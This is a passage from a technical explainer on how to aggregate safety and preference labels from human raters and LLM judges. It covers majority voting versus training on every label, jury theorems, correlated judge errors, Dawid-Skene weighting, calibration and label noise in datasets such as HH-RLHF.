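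The two methods can learn the same boundary between safe and unsafe even when the model's capacity is limited. This happens in the setting Cheng and colleagues study, where the features follow a normal distribution and logistic regression can't reproduce S_m exactly. With finite data, however, the two methods learn at different speeds.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models, with *p* as the share of raters who prefer the first output. However, a reward model gives each output a single score, which limits how well it can represent groups with opposite preferences.

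### Models that write their answers

Many guard models are language models that write the word "safe" or "unsafe", while chatbots write whole replies. Developers usually train both with cross-entropy on each token (a word or piece of a word), so the same derivation applies. A model trained on conflicting answers to the same question gets the lowest loss by giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the data.

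What the user sees also depends on a setting called temperature, *T*, which controls how the system picks from these probabilities. The system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them, so a model that has learned a probability of 0.6 for "unsafe" writes it on 60% of attempts. At 0.5 it does so on 69% of attempts, at 0.2 on 88% and at 0.1 on 98%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

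Lowering the temperature thus has much the same effect as training on majority labels. Sampling at temperature 0.5 turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.3 into 0.16, almost exactly what a model learns from the majority of five raters. An operator can change the temperature at any time, whereas the developer fixes the size of the panel before training.

For a guard model with two possible answers, greedy decoding is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. An operator who wants to flag everything above 0.2 has to use the model's probability for "unsafe" instead of the word it outputs.

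Longer replies are harder to compare to a vote, because the same decision can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of the people who wrote a chatbot's training replies answered a borderline question and 40% refused. If all the refusals start with the same word and the answers are split evenly among three openings, each of those openings appears in 20% of the replies. Greedy decoding then produces a refusal, even though most of the writers answered.

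### The "transcendence" result

If low temperature works like a vote, a model could outperform every person it learned from, as a crowd sometimes does. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and worked out when it can happen.

In one theory, several experts answer the same questions, and each answer in the training data comes from a randomly chosen expert. A model trained with cross-entropy learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. At temperature 1, its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best expert if and only if always giving the answer with the highest average probability would beat that expert.

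A small example shows why this can happen. Two chess players each find the good move in some position 45% of the time. The rest of the time, one always makes a particular blunder and the other always makes a different one. In the averaged data, the good move has 45% and each blunder has 27.5%. A model that samples at temperature 1 is no better than the players, but at a very low temperature it nearly always finds the good move. The model in effect counts moves across many games, whereas in an ordinary vote each player would name their usual move, which is a blunder.

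Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training models with about 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

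For the weakest training set, the researchers also estimated how much the low temperature helped in each position. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

The third model's failure suggests that the vote works only when mistakes vary. Higher-rated players' moves varied less in common positions, and Zhang and colleagues think these players' errors therefore no longer cancel out. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three datasets, and the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames.

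Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a fixed fraction of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, independently of the other experts. After training on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model with greedy decoding answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

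A vote can't fix errors that the experts share. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still outperform the experts despite shared errors if they write more often about the subjects they know, so that correct statements outnumber the common misconception in the data. Safety datasets rarely have this pattern, since developers usually assign outputs to raters without regard to what each rater knows.

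The result for experts who know 20% of the facts also depends on having many possible wrong answers. Their errors were spread over many names, so the right name was still the most common. A binary safety label has only one wrong answer, so every mistake adds to it. If raters were right about an output 20% of the time, greedy decoding would always produce the wrong label for it. When raters disagree because of their values, sampling at low temperature produces the most popular view, whether or not a correct one exists.

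### Do trained language models reproduce the proportions?

The derivations describe an ideal model with unlimited data. Recent experiments show that real language models can come close to matching the proportions in their training data, though they don't always.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the largest of the main models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 49% of the probability it split between the two, almost exactly its 50% share of the data. Models preferred the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions were false, and on 90% of problems when 80% were false.

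Random errors gave a different result. A model of the same size put 59% of the probability on the correct solution and spread the other 41% across all the possible errors. It couldn't predict which error would appear, so it favored the correct solution, which it could predict. Safety labels are closer to the consistent case, because the only alternative to "unsafe" is "safe".

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data, gives similar results. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models fine-tuned on two conflicting answers to the same questions gave both answers nearly equal average probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL. The remaining probability went to other answers, and for one model, OPT, the two conflicting answers totaled only 0.69.

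In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) studied real human disagreement by fine-tuning four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, they compared the probability that two independent answers from the model match with the probability that two people's answers match. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 training examples, the median for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level.

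Smaller datasets could make things worse. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level of agreement, but early in fine-tuning, its answers on one survey matched each other more than twice as often as people's did. If a developer has only a few hundred labels, keeping all of them may not produce the right proportions.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the probability that two raters' answers match and the probability that two of the model's answers match differ by at most the square root of KL(*p*‖*q*). As training brings the divergence towards zero, the variety of the model's answers must therefore approach that of the raters. But the variety can be the same even when the model and the raters favour different answers. If 60% of raters answer yes and the model says yes 40% of the time, two answers match 52% of the time in both cases. A good score on this measure therefore shows that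 the model's answers are about as varied as the raters', but not that the model favours the same answer.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports better predictions from training on the proportions of answers than from repeating the input once for each person's answer, and the difference is larger than rounding could explain. According to the derivation, the choice shouldn't matter because the two losses have the same minimum. But training runs are finite, and individual answers pull the model back and forth more on the way to that minimum. Training on the proportions also clearly beat training on the most common answer alone.

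Language models that haven't been trained on the raters' labels are less reliable. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that human raters had probably used for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They estimated the share of raters who would choose each label in two ways, by asking the model for it directly and by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On items that had strongly divided the raters, asking directly was more accurate in 98% of comparisons. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority label, probably because the question asked for the most likely label and the temperature was 0.6 or 0.7, both of which favour the most common answer.

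In 82% of comparisons, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on these divided items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually responded as if all raters would apply the guidelines the same way.

The same study also trained two much smaller models on the raters' proportions, and these often beat the large ones. On comparisons of chatbot replies that strongly divided raters, one of the small models, ModernBERT, was off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best large model. But Ni and colleagues had selected these items so that between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority, so a model that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.17. On a random sample of chatbot reply comparisons, ModernBERT's predictions barely correlated with how much the raters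 disagreed, so it may have learned little more than to guess near 0.5.

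## When does a majority vote remove labelling errors?

So far the target has been the proportion of raters who chose each label, but developers often want the votes to give them the correct label. If a safety policy plainly allows safety warnings, the correct label for the reply about household cleaners is "safe", and the three raters who flagged it were wrong. Researchers call such errors label noise, a term that assumes a correct label exists. Some disputed outputs may not have one, but we will assume for now that every output does. A majority vote can then remove a lot of noise, remove none or add some, depending on the mistakes that raters make.

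### Random errors, missed classes and misleading items

A rater may press the wrong button or lose concentration on one item in twenty. These random errors don't depend on the item's content, so different raters make them on different items.

Other errors depend on the correct label. A hurried rater might miss 30% of unsafe outputs but wrongly flag only 5% of safe ones. Sensitivity (the share of unsafe outputs the rater flags) and specificity (the share of safe outputs the rater passes) together describe this rater better than a single accuracy figure.

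Errors can also depend on the item being labelled. For example, a reply might recommend a dose of painkiller that is fine for an adult but dangerous for a small child. Most raters without medical training will approve it, all for the same reason. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that comparisons between outputs typically contain such item-dependent errors, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and that existing remedies are largely heuristic.

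### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which voters choose between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

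The formula is S_m from the previous section, with *a* in place of the unsafe share. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone.

| Independent raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
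|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% |

The votes alone can't show whether raters are wrong more often than they are right. Raters who are right 40% of the time produce the same splits as raters who are right 60% of the time, but with the correct and incorrect labels swapped.

Raters are rarely wrong on most of a dataset, but they can easily be wrong on most items of one kind, such as doses for children. They can also be right overall and still miss most unsafe outputs, in which case a majority vote misses more of them than a single rater would.

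### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who work separately can still fail the independence condition. They read the same guidelines, speak the same language and lack the same medical training, and each of these shared causes makes them right or wrong together. Differences in question difficulty alone are enough to break independence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that even if votes on any single question are independent, votes across a dataset are not, because all the voters do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones.

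Suppose raters are again right 70% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies by output. Each is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the outputs and only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contains traps like the child's dose. The majority of three is right on 97.2% of the ordinary outputs and 2.8% of the traps, or 73.6% overall. Its accuracy rises to 74.6% with five raters and 75.0% with nine, and would still be 75.0% with a thousand. Adding raters removes the scattered mistakes on ordinary outputs but makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the traps.

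This matches a later jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances favour the truth. To get beyond 75%, the developer would need a rater who knows about doses, or a guideline on what the others should check.

Agreement also becomes much weaker evidence that a label is correct. If nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are wrong in about one case in 2,000 (assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs). In the example with traps, nine raters who all agree are wrong a quarter of the time.

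A formula from survey statistics converts this dependence into a number of effective votes. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters' errors, then

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

In the example, *r* is 0.57, so nine raters are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Adding more raters cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, or 1.75.

### How often language-model judges err together

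Several of the newer safety datasets take their labels from a vote of language models, so this correlation matters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three collections of language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct.

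On the first collection, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently at their individual rates. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

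Some of that gap may come from the reference, since a majority of a hundred people is an unreliable standard for items that divide them. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired replies with fixed correct answers. The table shows these results alongside two from other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers sorted speakers at city council meetings.

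| Source and task | Judges | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | – | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | 3 | – | 87.7% | 86.7% |

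The last column slightly favors the single judge, because a developer can't know which judge is best without some correctly labeled items. Voting improved the council classifiers' result by a point. All three classifiers used the same model but received different inputs, and 24 to 30% of each one's errors were errors that the other two didn't make.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong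 answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Binary safety labels allow only one wrong answer, so the risk of shared errors depends entirely on how often models err on the same outputs.

A much larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three collections of puzzles and still got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also tested a different panel on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, the closest of these tasks to safety labelling. By another measure, that panel's deviations from the human labels were about as varied as those of 2.8 independently drawn human labels. A developer can do better by choosing judges that make different errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less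 accurate judges whose errors overlapped less, which raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes of models from the Qwen3 family on a test of paired replies. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain of about eight items out of 419. The one model's three repeated judgments in the DT-Guard dataset may therefore have been little more reliable than a single judgment.

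When developers send only disputed items to experts, unanimous mistakes are the greatest concern because the experts never see them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested three-model panels on medical questions and found that many of their high-risk errors were unanimous.

Human raters share errors too, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes on the language puzzles were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, assuming the raters were interchangeable.

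### Giving better raters more weight

If some raters are more accurate than others, giving each an equal vote wastes information. For example, if three independent raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first rater's labels alone.

The raters' accuracies can't be known without knowing the correct labels, so Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 to estimate both together. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, set out a simple version in which every rater *i* has a single accuracy *a_i*. Here *x_ij* is 1 if rater *i* flags item *j* and 0 if not, and *y_j* is the current estimate of the probability that item *j* is unsafe. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation, runs as follows.

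1. Start with a guess for every *y_j*, such as the fraction of raters who flagged the item.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as if those guesses were right (the maximisation step). Over N items, this is *a_i* = (1/N) · Σ_j [ *x_ij* · *y_j* + (1 − *x_ij*) · (1 − *y_j*) ].
3. Recalculate every *y_j* from the accuracies (the expectation step). Multiply together *a_i* for each rater who flagged the item and 1 − *a_i* for each who passed it, and call the product U. Do the reverse to get V. The new *y_j* is U / (U + V).
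4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If step 2 correctly estimates the accuracies of the three raters above as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first rater flagged an output, then U = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and V = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The output is therefore unsafe with probability 0.8, even though the majority labelled it safe. The full Dawid-Skene model works in the same way but estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity separately.

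Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, proved how much a plain majority loses. With many independent raters, the error rate of the best possible method shrinks roughly like e^(−m·I), where

I = −(1/m) · Σ ln( 2 · √( a_i · (1 − a_i) ) )

A larger exponent I means errors disappear faster as raters are added. The majority vote has its own exponent, J, which is never larger than I and equals it only if all raters are equally accurate. If half the raters are right 90% of the time and half 60% of the time, I is 0.27 and J is 0.17, so a plain vote needs nearly 60% more raters to reach the same low error rate. These results are for large panels and are only a rough guide for the usual three raters per item.

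The model can also go wrong because it assumes that raters err independently once the correct label is given. Kohli found that Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time on MNLI, slightly less often than the plain majority, and 89.5% of the time on AlphaNLI, slightly more often. Even weights based on the known correct labels raised accuracy on MNLI only to 72.2%. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that methods which assume independence can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges the developer adds. In one of their constructed cases, judges tend to all vote the same way, right or wrong, on outputs of one class and to split on outputs of the other. The amount of agreement therefore identifies the class almost perfectly, even though a single judge's vote gives no information about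 it.

GLAD, another widely used method, estimates a difficulty for each item as well as an ability for each rater (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026, *When Annotators Disagree*). It multiplies the rater's ability by the item's easiness and converts the product into a probability of being right, 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1 and 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. Easiness can't be negative, so a competent rater never does worse than guessing, even on the hardest item. GLAD therefore can't represent the child's dose, where competent raters are mostly wrong.

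### When an unusual rater looks unreliable

All these methods estimate a rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the other raters' labels. Suppose five people label 100 replies, of which 30 are unsafe, and 20 of those 30 contain a coded insult that only one rater recognises. That rater flags all 30, while the other four flag only the ten obvious ones. Dawid-Skene would estimate that the four make no errors and that the fifth wrongly flags 20 of 90 safe replies, even though the fifth found every unsafe reply and the others found only a third of them.

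A rater with unusual values can look the same in the data as one who makes many errors. Someone who is much stricter than others about sexual content will often be outvoted on it and get a low reliability score. That person's labels then also get a low weight on replies about weapons or medicines, where their judgment may be as good as anyone's. Wawa, a simpler method, has the same problem because it weights raters by how often they agree with the majority.

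Gao and Zhou prove that such a loss can happen even with unlimited raters. In their example, half the raters are right 80% of the time on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half have the opposite skills. Dawid-Skene estimates each rater's accuracy mostly from the common items, so it gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at those and does badly on the rare ones. A plain majority vote counts both groups equally, and its error rate falls exponentially as raters are added. Dawid-Skene does better in another of the paper's examples, where a few experts are mixed with a crowd who guess at random. The majority vote then does little better than guessing, while Dawid-Skene identifies the experts. Down-weighting thus works well for careless raters but badly for raters who know or value something different, and the developer can't tell which sort they have from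 a low score alone.

### Is a 60% vote a 60% chance of being unsafe?

The fraction of raters who flag an output estimates the share of all potential raters who would call it unsafe, but developers sometimes also read it as the probability that the output is truly unsafe. That reading is calibrated only if, for example, 60% of the outputs flagged by 60% of their raters are truly unsafe.

The fraction of raters who vote "unsafe" generally doesn't equal the probability that the output is unsafe. Suppose half of all outputs are unsafe and five independent raters are each right 70% of the time. A three-to-two vote for "unsafe" is then right 70% of the time, and a four-to-one vote is right 93% of the time, so the fractions 0.6 and 0.8 are both too low. With a thousand such raters, about 70% will flag each unsafe output and about 30% will flag each safe one, so an output flagged by about 70% of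 them is almost certainly unsafe.

In October 2026, Singer, Arab and colleagues proved in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that, as the number of raters grows, vote fractions become calibrated if and only if the raters' average accuracy approaches 100% for every class. The proof assumes that raters err independently given the correct label, and it covers weighted votes as long as no small group of raters dominates. By contrast, a method that applies Bayes' rule with the raters' true error rates is calibrated for any number of raters.

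Singer and colleagues then checked 39 datasets labeled by people. Majority vote fractions were underconfident on average, as the theorem suggests, and differed from the actual frequency of correct labels by about 12 percentage points. Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident, with slightly larger gaps, probably because both treat shared errors as independent evidence, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Rescaling the probabilities with a fitted temperature, as in the previous section, cut the gap to about 6 points for Dawid-Skene and GLAD but only to 10.6 for majority vote. Fitting the temperature requires items with known correct labels.

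### What a model does with the errors that remain

Some labels are still wrong after any vote. If these errors are random and equally common in both classes, they do limited harm to a model with plenty of data. For example, if five raters are each right 70% of the time, 16% of their majority labels are wrong, so the model learns to give truly unsafe outputs a 0.84 probability of being unsafe and safe outputs a 0.16 probability. The model is underconfident, but a threshold of 0.5 still classifies both kinds of output correctly.

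Errors that depend on the class can push the model across that threshold. If each rater catches 40% of unsafe outputs, the majority of five catches 32%, and the model learns to give a plainly unsafe output a 0.32 probability of being unsafe. Errors that depend on the item are worse, because the model learns them as if they were part of the policy. If raters consistently mark replies that recommend dangerous doses for children as safe, more data of the same kind makes the model more confident that such replies are safe. Krestnikov's models similarly learned a consistent but false mathematical rule as readily as the true one.

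With limited data, a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, even random ones. It then scores well on its training set but may repeat the mistakes on similar new outputs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns in noisy comparisons, which obscures the preferences the models should learn.

Developers can try to correct the training loss instead of the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a fraction ε of the comparisons are the wrong way round, the corrected loss is

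corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · (loss on the recorded label) − ε · (loss on the opposite label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε. If the loss is A on the true label and B on the false one, averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the terms in B and leaves exactly A. The model therefore trains, on average, as if all the labels were right. At ε = 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero.

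The correction becomes less stable as ε rises. With ε = 0.2 the two losses get weights of 1.33 and −0.33, but with ε = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, so chance variation in the data has a much larger effect. The correction also assumes that errors are random and occur at a known rate. Tests often assume random errors too. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, tests a different correction by swapping up to 30% of comparisons at random, which is the easiest kind of noise to correct.

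Bucarelli and colleagues estimate the error rate from how often raters agree. If two raters err independently and are each right with probability *a*, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². The 82% agreement on safety in BeaverTails would then imply that raters are right 90% of the time, and the 61% agreement on which output is less harmful would imply 73%. These estimates would be too high if raters share errors, and too low if some disagreements come from differences in values. A developer who trains on majority labels has to correct for the vote's error rate, which differs from a single rater's.

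### How noisy are preference and safety data?

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real noise rates between 5 and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600) are noisy. HH-RLHF is a widely used collection of human judgments about which chatbot reply is more helpful or less harmful. Any such estimate needs a stand-in for the correct answer, and many pairs of replies probably have no correct answer. The 39% is therefore better read as a measure of how contestable the data are than as a count of mistakes.

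Inconsistency within one rater's scores is easier to interpret as noise than disagreement between raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts in two datasets, both of which include safety questions. Typical raters routinely showed large inconsistencies, so removing the worst raters would leave much of this noise.

Other labels look wrong but correctly answer a different question. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two preference datasets before safety training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it judged 82% of the preferred replies unsafe, because raters had picked the safer of two replies and often both were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, it judged 87% of the rejected replies safe. Only 12% of the 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too,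 but most of this mismatch arises because raters were asked to compare two replies, not to judge whether each was safe. A larger panel answering the same question would reproduce the mismatch.

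## Is it better to train on the majority label or on every label?

Taking a majority vote removes some of the raters' mistakes, but it also discards how close the vote was. With unlimited data, models trained on majority labels and models trained on every label often learn the same boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, but one method may need far fewer outputs to learn it. Cheng and colleagues worked out which method needs fewer, and when the answer reverses.

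### Raters who share one boundary

In their logistic model, an output with features *x* gets a score θ·x, the sum of its features multiplied by the weights θ, and each rater flags it with probability

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

All *m* raters have the same θ and label independently. Half of them would flag an output with a score of 0, which lies on the boundary, compared with 88% at a score of 2 and 12% at −2.

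The direction of θ, meaning the weights relative to each other, determines which outputs fall on the unsafe side. The length of θ determines how quickly raters go from divided to unanimous as outputs move away from the boundary.

The developer collects *m* labels for each of *n* outputs and fits a logistic regression, either to all *n·m* labels or to the *n* majority labels. Cheng and colleagues calculate how much the learned direction would vary if the developer repeated this with fresh data. The table gives the rates, without constant factors, for large *n* and normally distributed features. The rates for majority labels also assume a large panel.

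| | Trained on every label | Trained on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, noise model right | 1/(n·m) | 1/(n·√m) |
| Variance of the direction, noise model wrong | 1/n | 1/(n·√m) |
| Length of the weights | Right, or off by a factor that doesn't grow with m | Too large by a factor of about √m |

With the right noise model, a developer who uses every label can halve the variance by doubling the number of raters, while one who uses majority labels has to quadruple the number of raters to do the same.

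A better method for training on majority labels wouldn't close this gap. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for raters who follow the formula above, no method that uses only majority labels can beat the 1/√m rate. The length of θ is even harder to recover. Different combinations of panel size, noise and length can produce exactly the same majority labels, so a developer who knows neither the panel size nor the noise can't recover the length at all. Even if the developer knows both, the best possible estimate of the length gets less precise as the panel grows.

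### Why a large vote discards so much

A label helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe content only if the rater could plausibly have chosen either label. Labels on a bomb recipe barely help, because raters were almost certain to flag it.

After a majority vote of *m* raters, the label is uncertain only for outputs where the share of raters who would call them unsafe is within about 0.5/√m of one half. With 25 raters, that range is 0.4 to 0.6, and with 100 it is 0.45 to 0.55. The proportion of outputs in this range shrinks as 1/√m, so after the vote, the *n·m* ratings of *n* outputs carry about as much information as *n*·√m separate labels.

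We can calculate how much information the majority label keeps about a single output's unsafe share by using Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. The table gives the majority label's information as a percentage of the information in all the votes.

| Raters | Unsafe share 0.5 | Unsafe share 0.6 | Unsafe share 0.8 | Unsafe share 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
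| 3 | 75% | 73% | 53% | 18% |
| 5 | 70% | 66% | 35% | 4% |
| 25 | 65% | 45% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Most safety datasets use three raters per output. With three raters, the majority label keeps more than half of the information in the individual labels for any output that 20 to 80% of the rater pool would flag. The majority label loses a larger share of the information when the panel is large, and large panels are also the most expensive to collect labels from.

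The cost of voting therefore depends on how many outputs nearly split the pool. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β. The proportion of outputs whose unsafe share is within a small distance ε of one half shrinks like ε^β, and the variance of the majority-trained direction shrinks like

1 / m^(1 − β/2)

The table of rates assumes β = 1, where halving the distance halves the number of outputs within it. If β is close to 0, many outputs split the raters almost evenly, and the majority method improves almost as fast as 1/m. At β = 2, it gains nothing from extra raters. Above 2, it gets worse with more raters, because the majority labels become so clean that a boundary can separate them perfectly, and logistic regression then has no finite best weights. Using every label therefore has a larger advantage on easy problems than on noisy ones.

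### When the assumed noise is wrong

Real raters won't follow the logistic formula exactly. If each rater answers at random 10% of the time, even the most obvious bomb recipe gets flagged only 95% of the time, whereas the formula approaches 100%. The formula is also inexact when raters differ in skill, because the average of several logistic curves isn't a logistic curve.

Both methods still find the right direction eventually, but the one that uses every label stops benefiting much from extra raters. Its fitted curve now differs from the true unsafe share on each output, so the learned direction shifts depending on which outputs are in the dataset. Averaging out these shifts takes more outputs, because extra raters on the same outputs only measure the same mismatch more precisely. The majority method keeps its slower improvement as raters are added, because a larger vote is more likely to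 put each label on the correct side of the boundary, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason to clean labels when nobody can model the noise well. The argument is sound for large panels but inconclusive for a panel of three, where 1/√m is 0.58 and the constant factors could easily matter more.

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can also estimate each rater's curve from the data, then use those curves to train on every label. This restores the 1/m rate if the estimates become accurate as data accumulates. Methods such as Dawid-Skene and GLAD could supply the reliability estimates, but they have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

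### Tests on images

Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on two sets of human-labelled images. BlueBirds has 108 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two similar species, with 39 labels per photograph from online workers. The researchers reduced each photograph to 25 numbers, fitted both models with 1 to 35 raters per image, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Both models improved with more raters, and the one trained on every label had clearly lower classification and calibration error.

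CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. On the full set, the two methods hardly differed because more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, which a majority vote leaves unchanged. When the researchers kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of raters agreed, training on every label again gave lower error.

These tests slightly favour the every-label method, because they measured how often a model's verdict differed from individual raters' labels, and a model trained on every label is trained to do well on that measure. The result on the full CIFAR-10H set probably matters more to a safety team, whose data may also be mostly obvious cases. If so, the choice of labels will barely change the average error and will mainly affect the disputed outputs.

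In a larger simulation with 60,000 images, a neural network with adjustable accuracy simulated the raters' labels. Training on every label beat majority voting, Dawid-Skene and GLAD. But the simulated raters followed exactly the noise model that the every-label method assumed, so this was the best case for that method.

### Do separate labels win when raters are unreliable?

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this theory. They recommend separate labels when raters make many errors or when there are few raters per item, and a vote otherwise. They assume that every item has a correct label and that raters err independently, at rates that depend only on the class. Their main result for ordinary training compares an upper limit on each method's loss, measured against the correct labels. The limit is lower for separate labels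 if and only if

(e₁ − e_K) / (1 − 1/√η) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

Here e₁ is the error rate of a single label, e_K is the error rate after combining K labels, and N is the number of items. The factor η measures how much the K separate labels increase the effective amount of data, and δ is the accepted probability that the limits fail.

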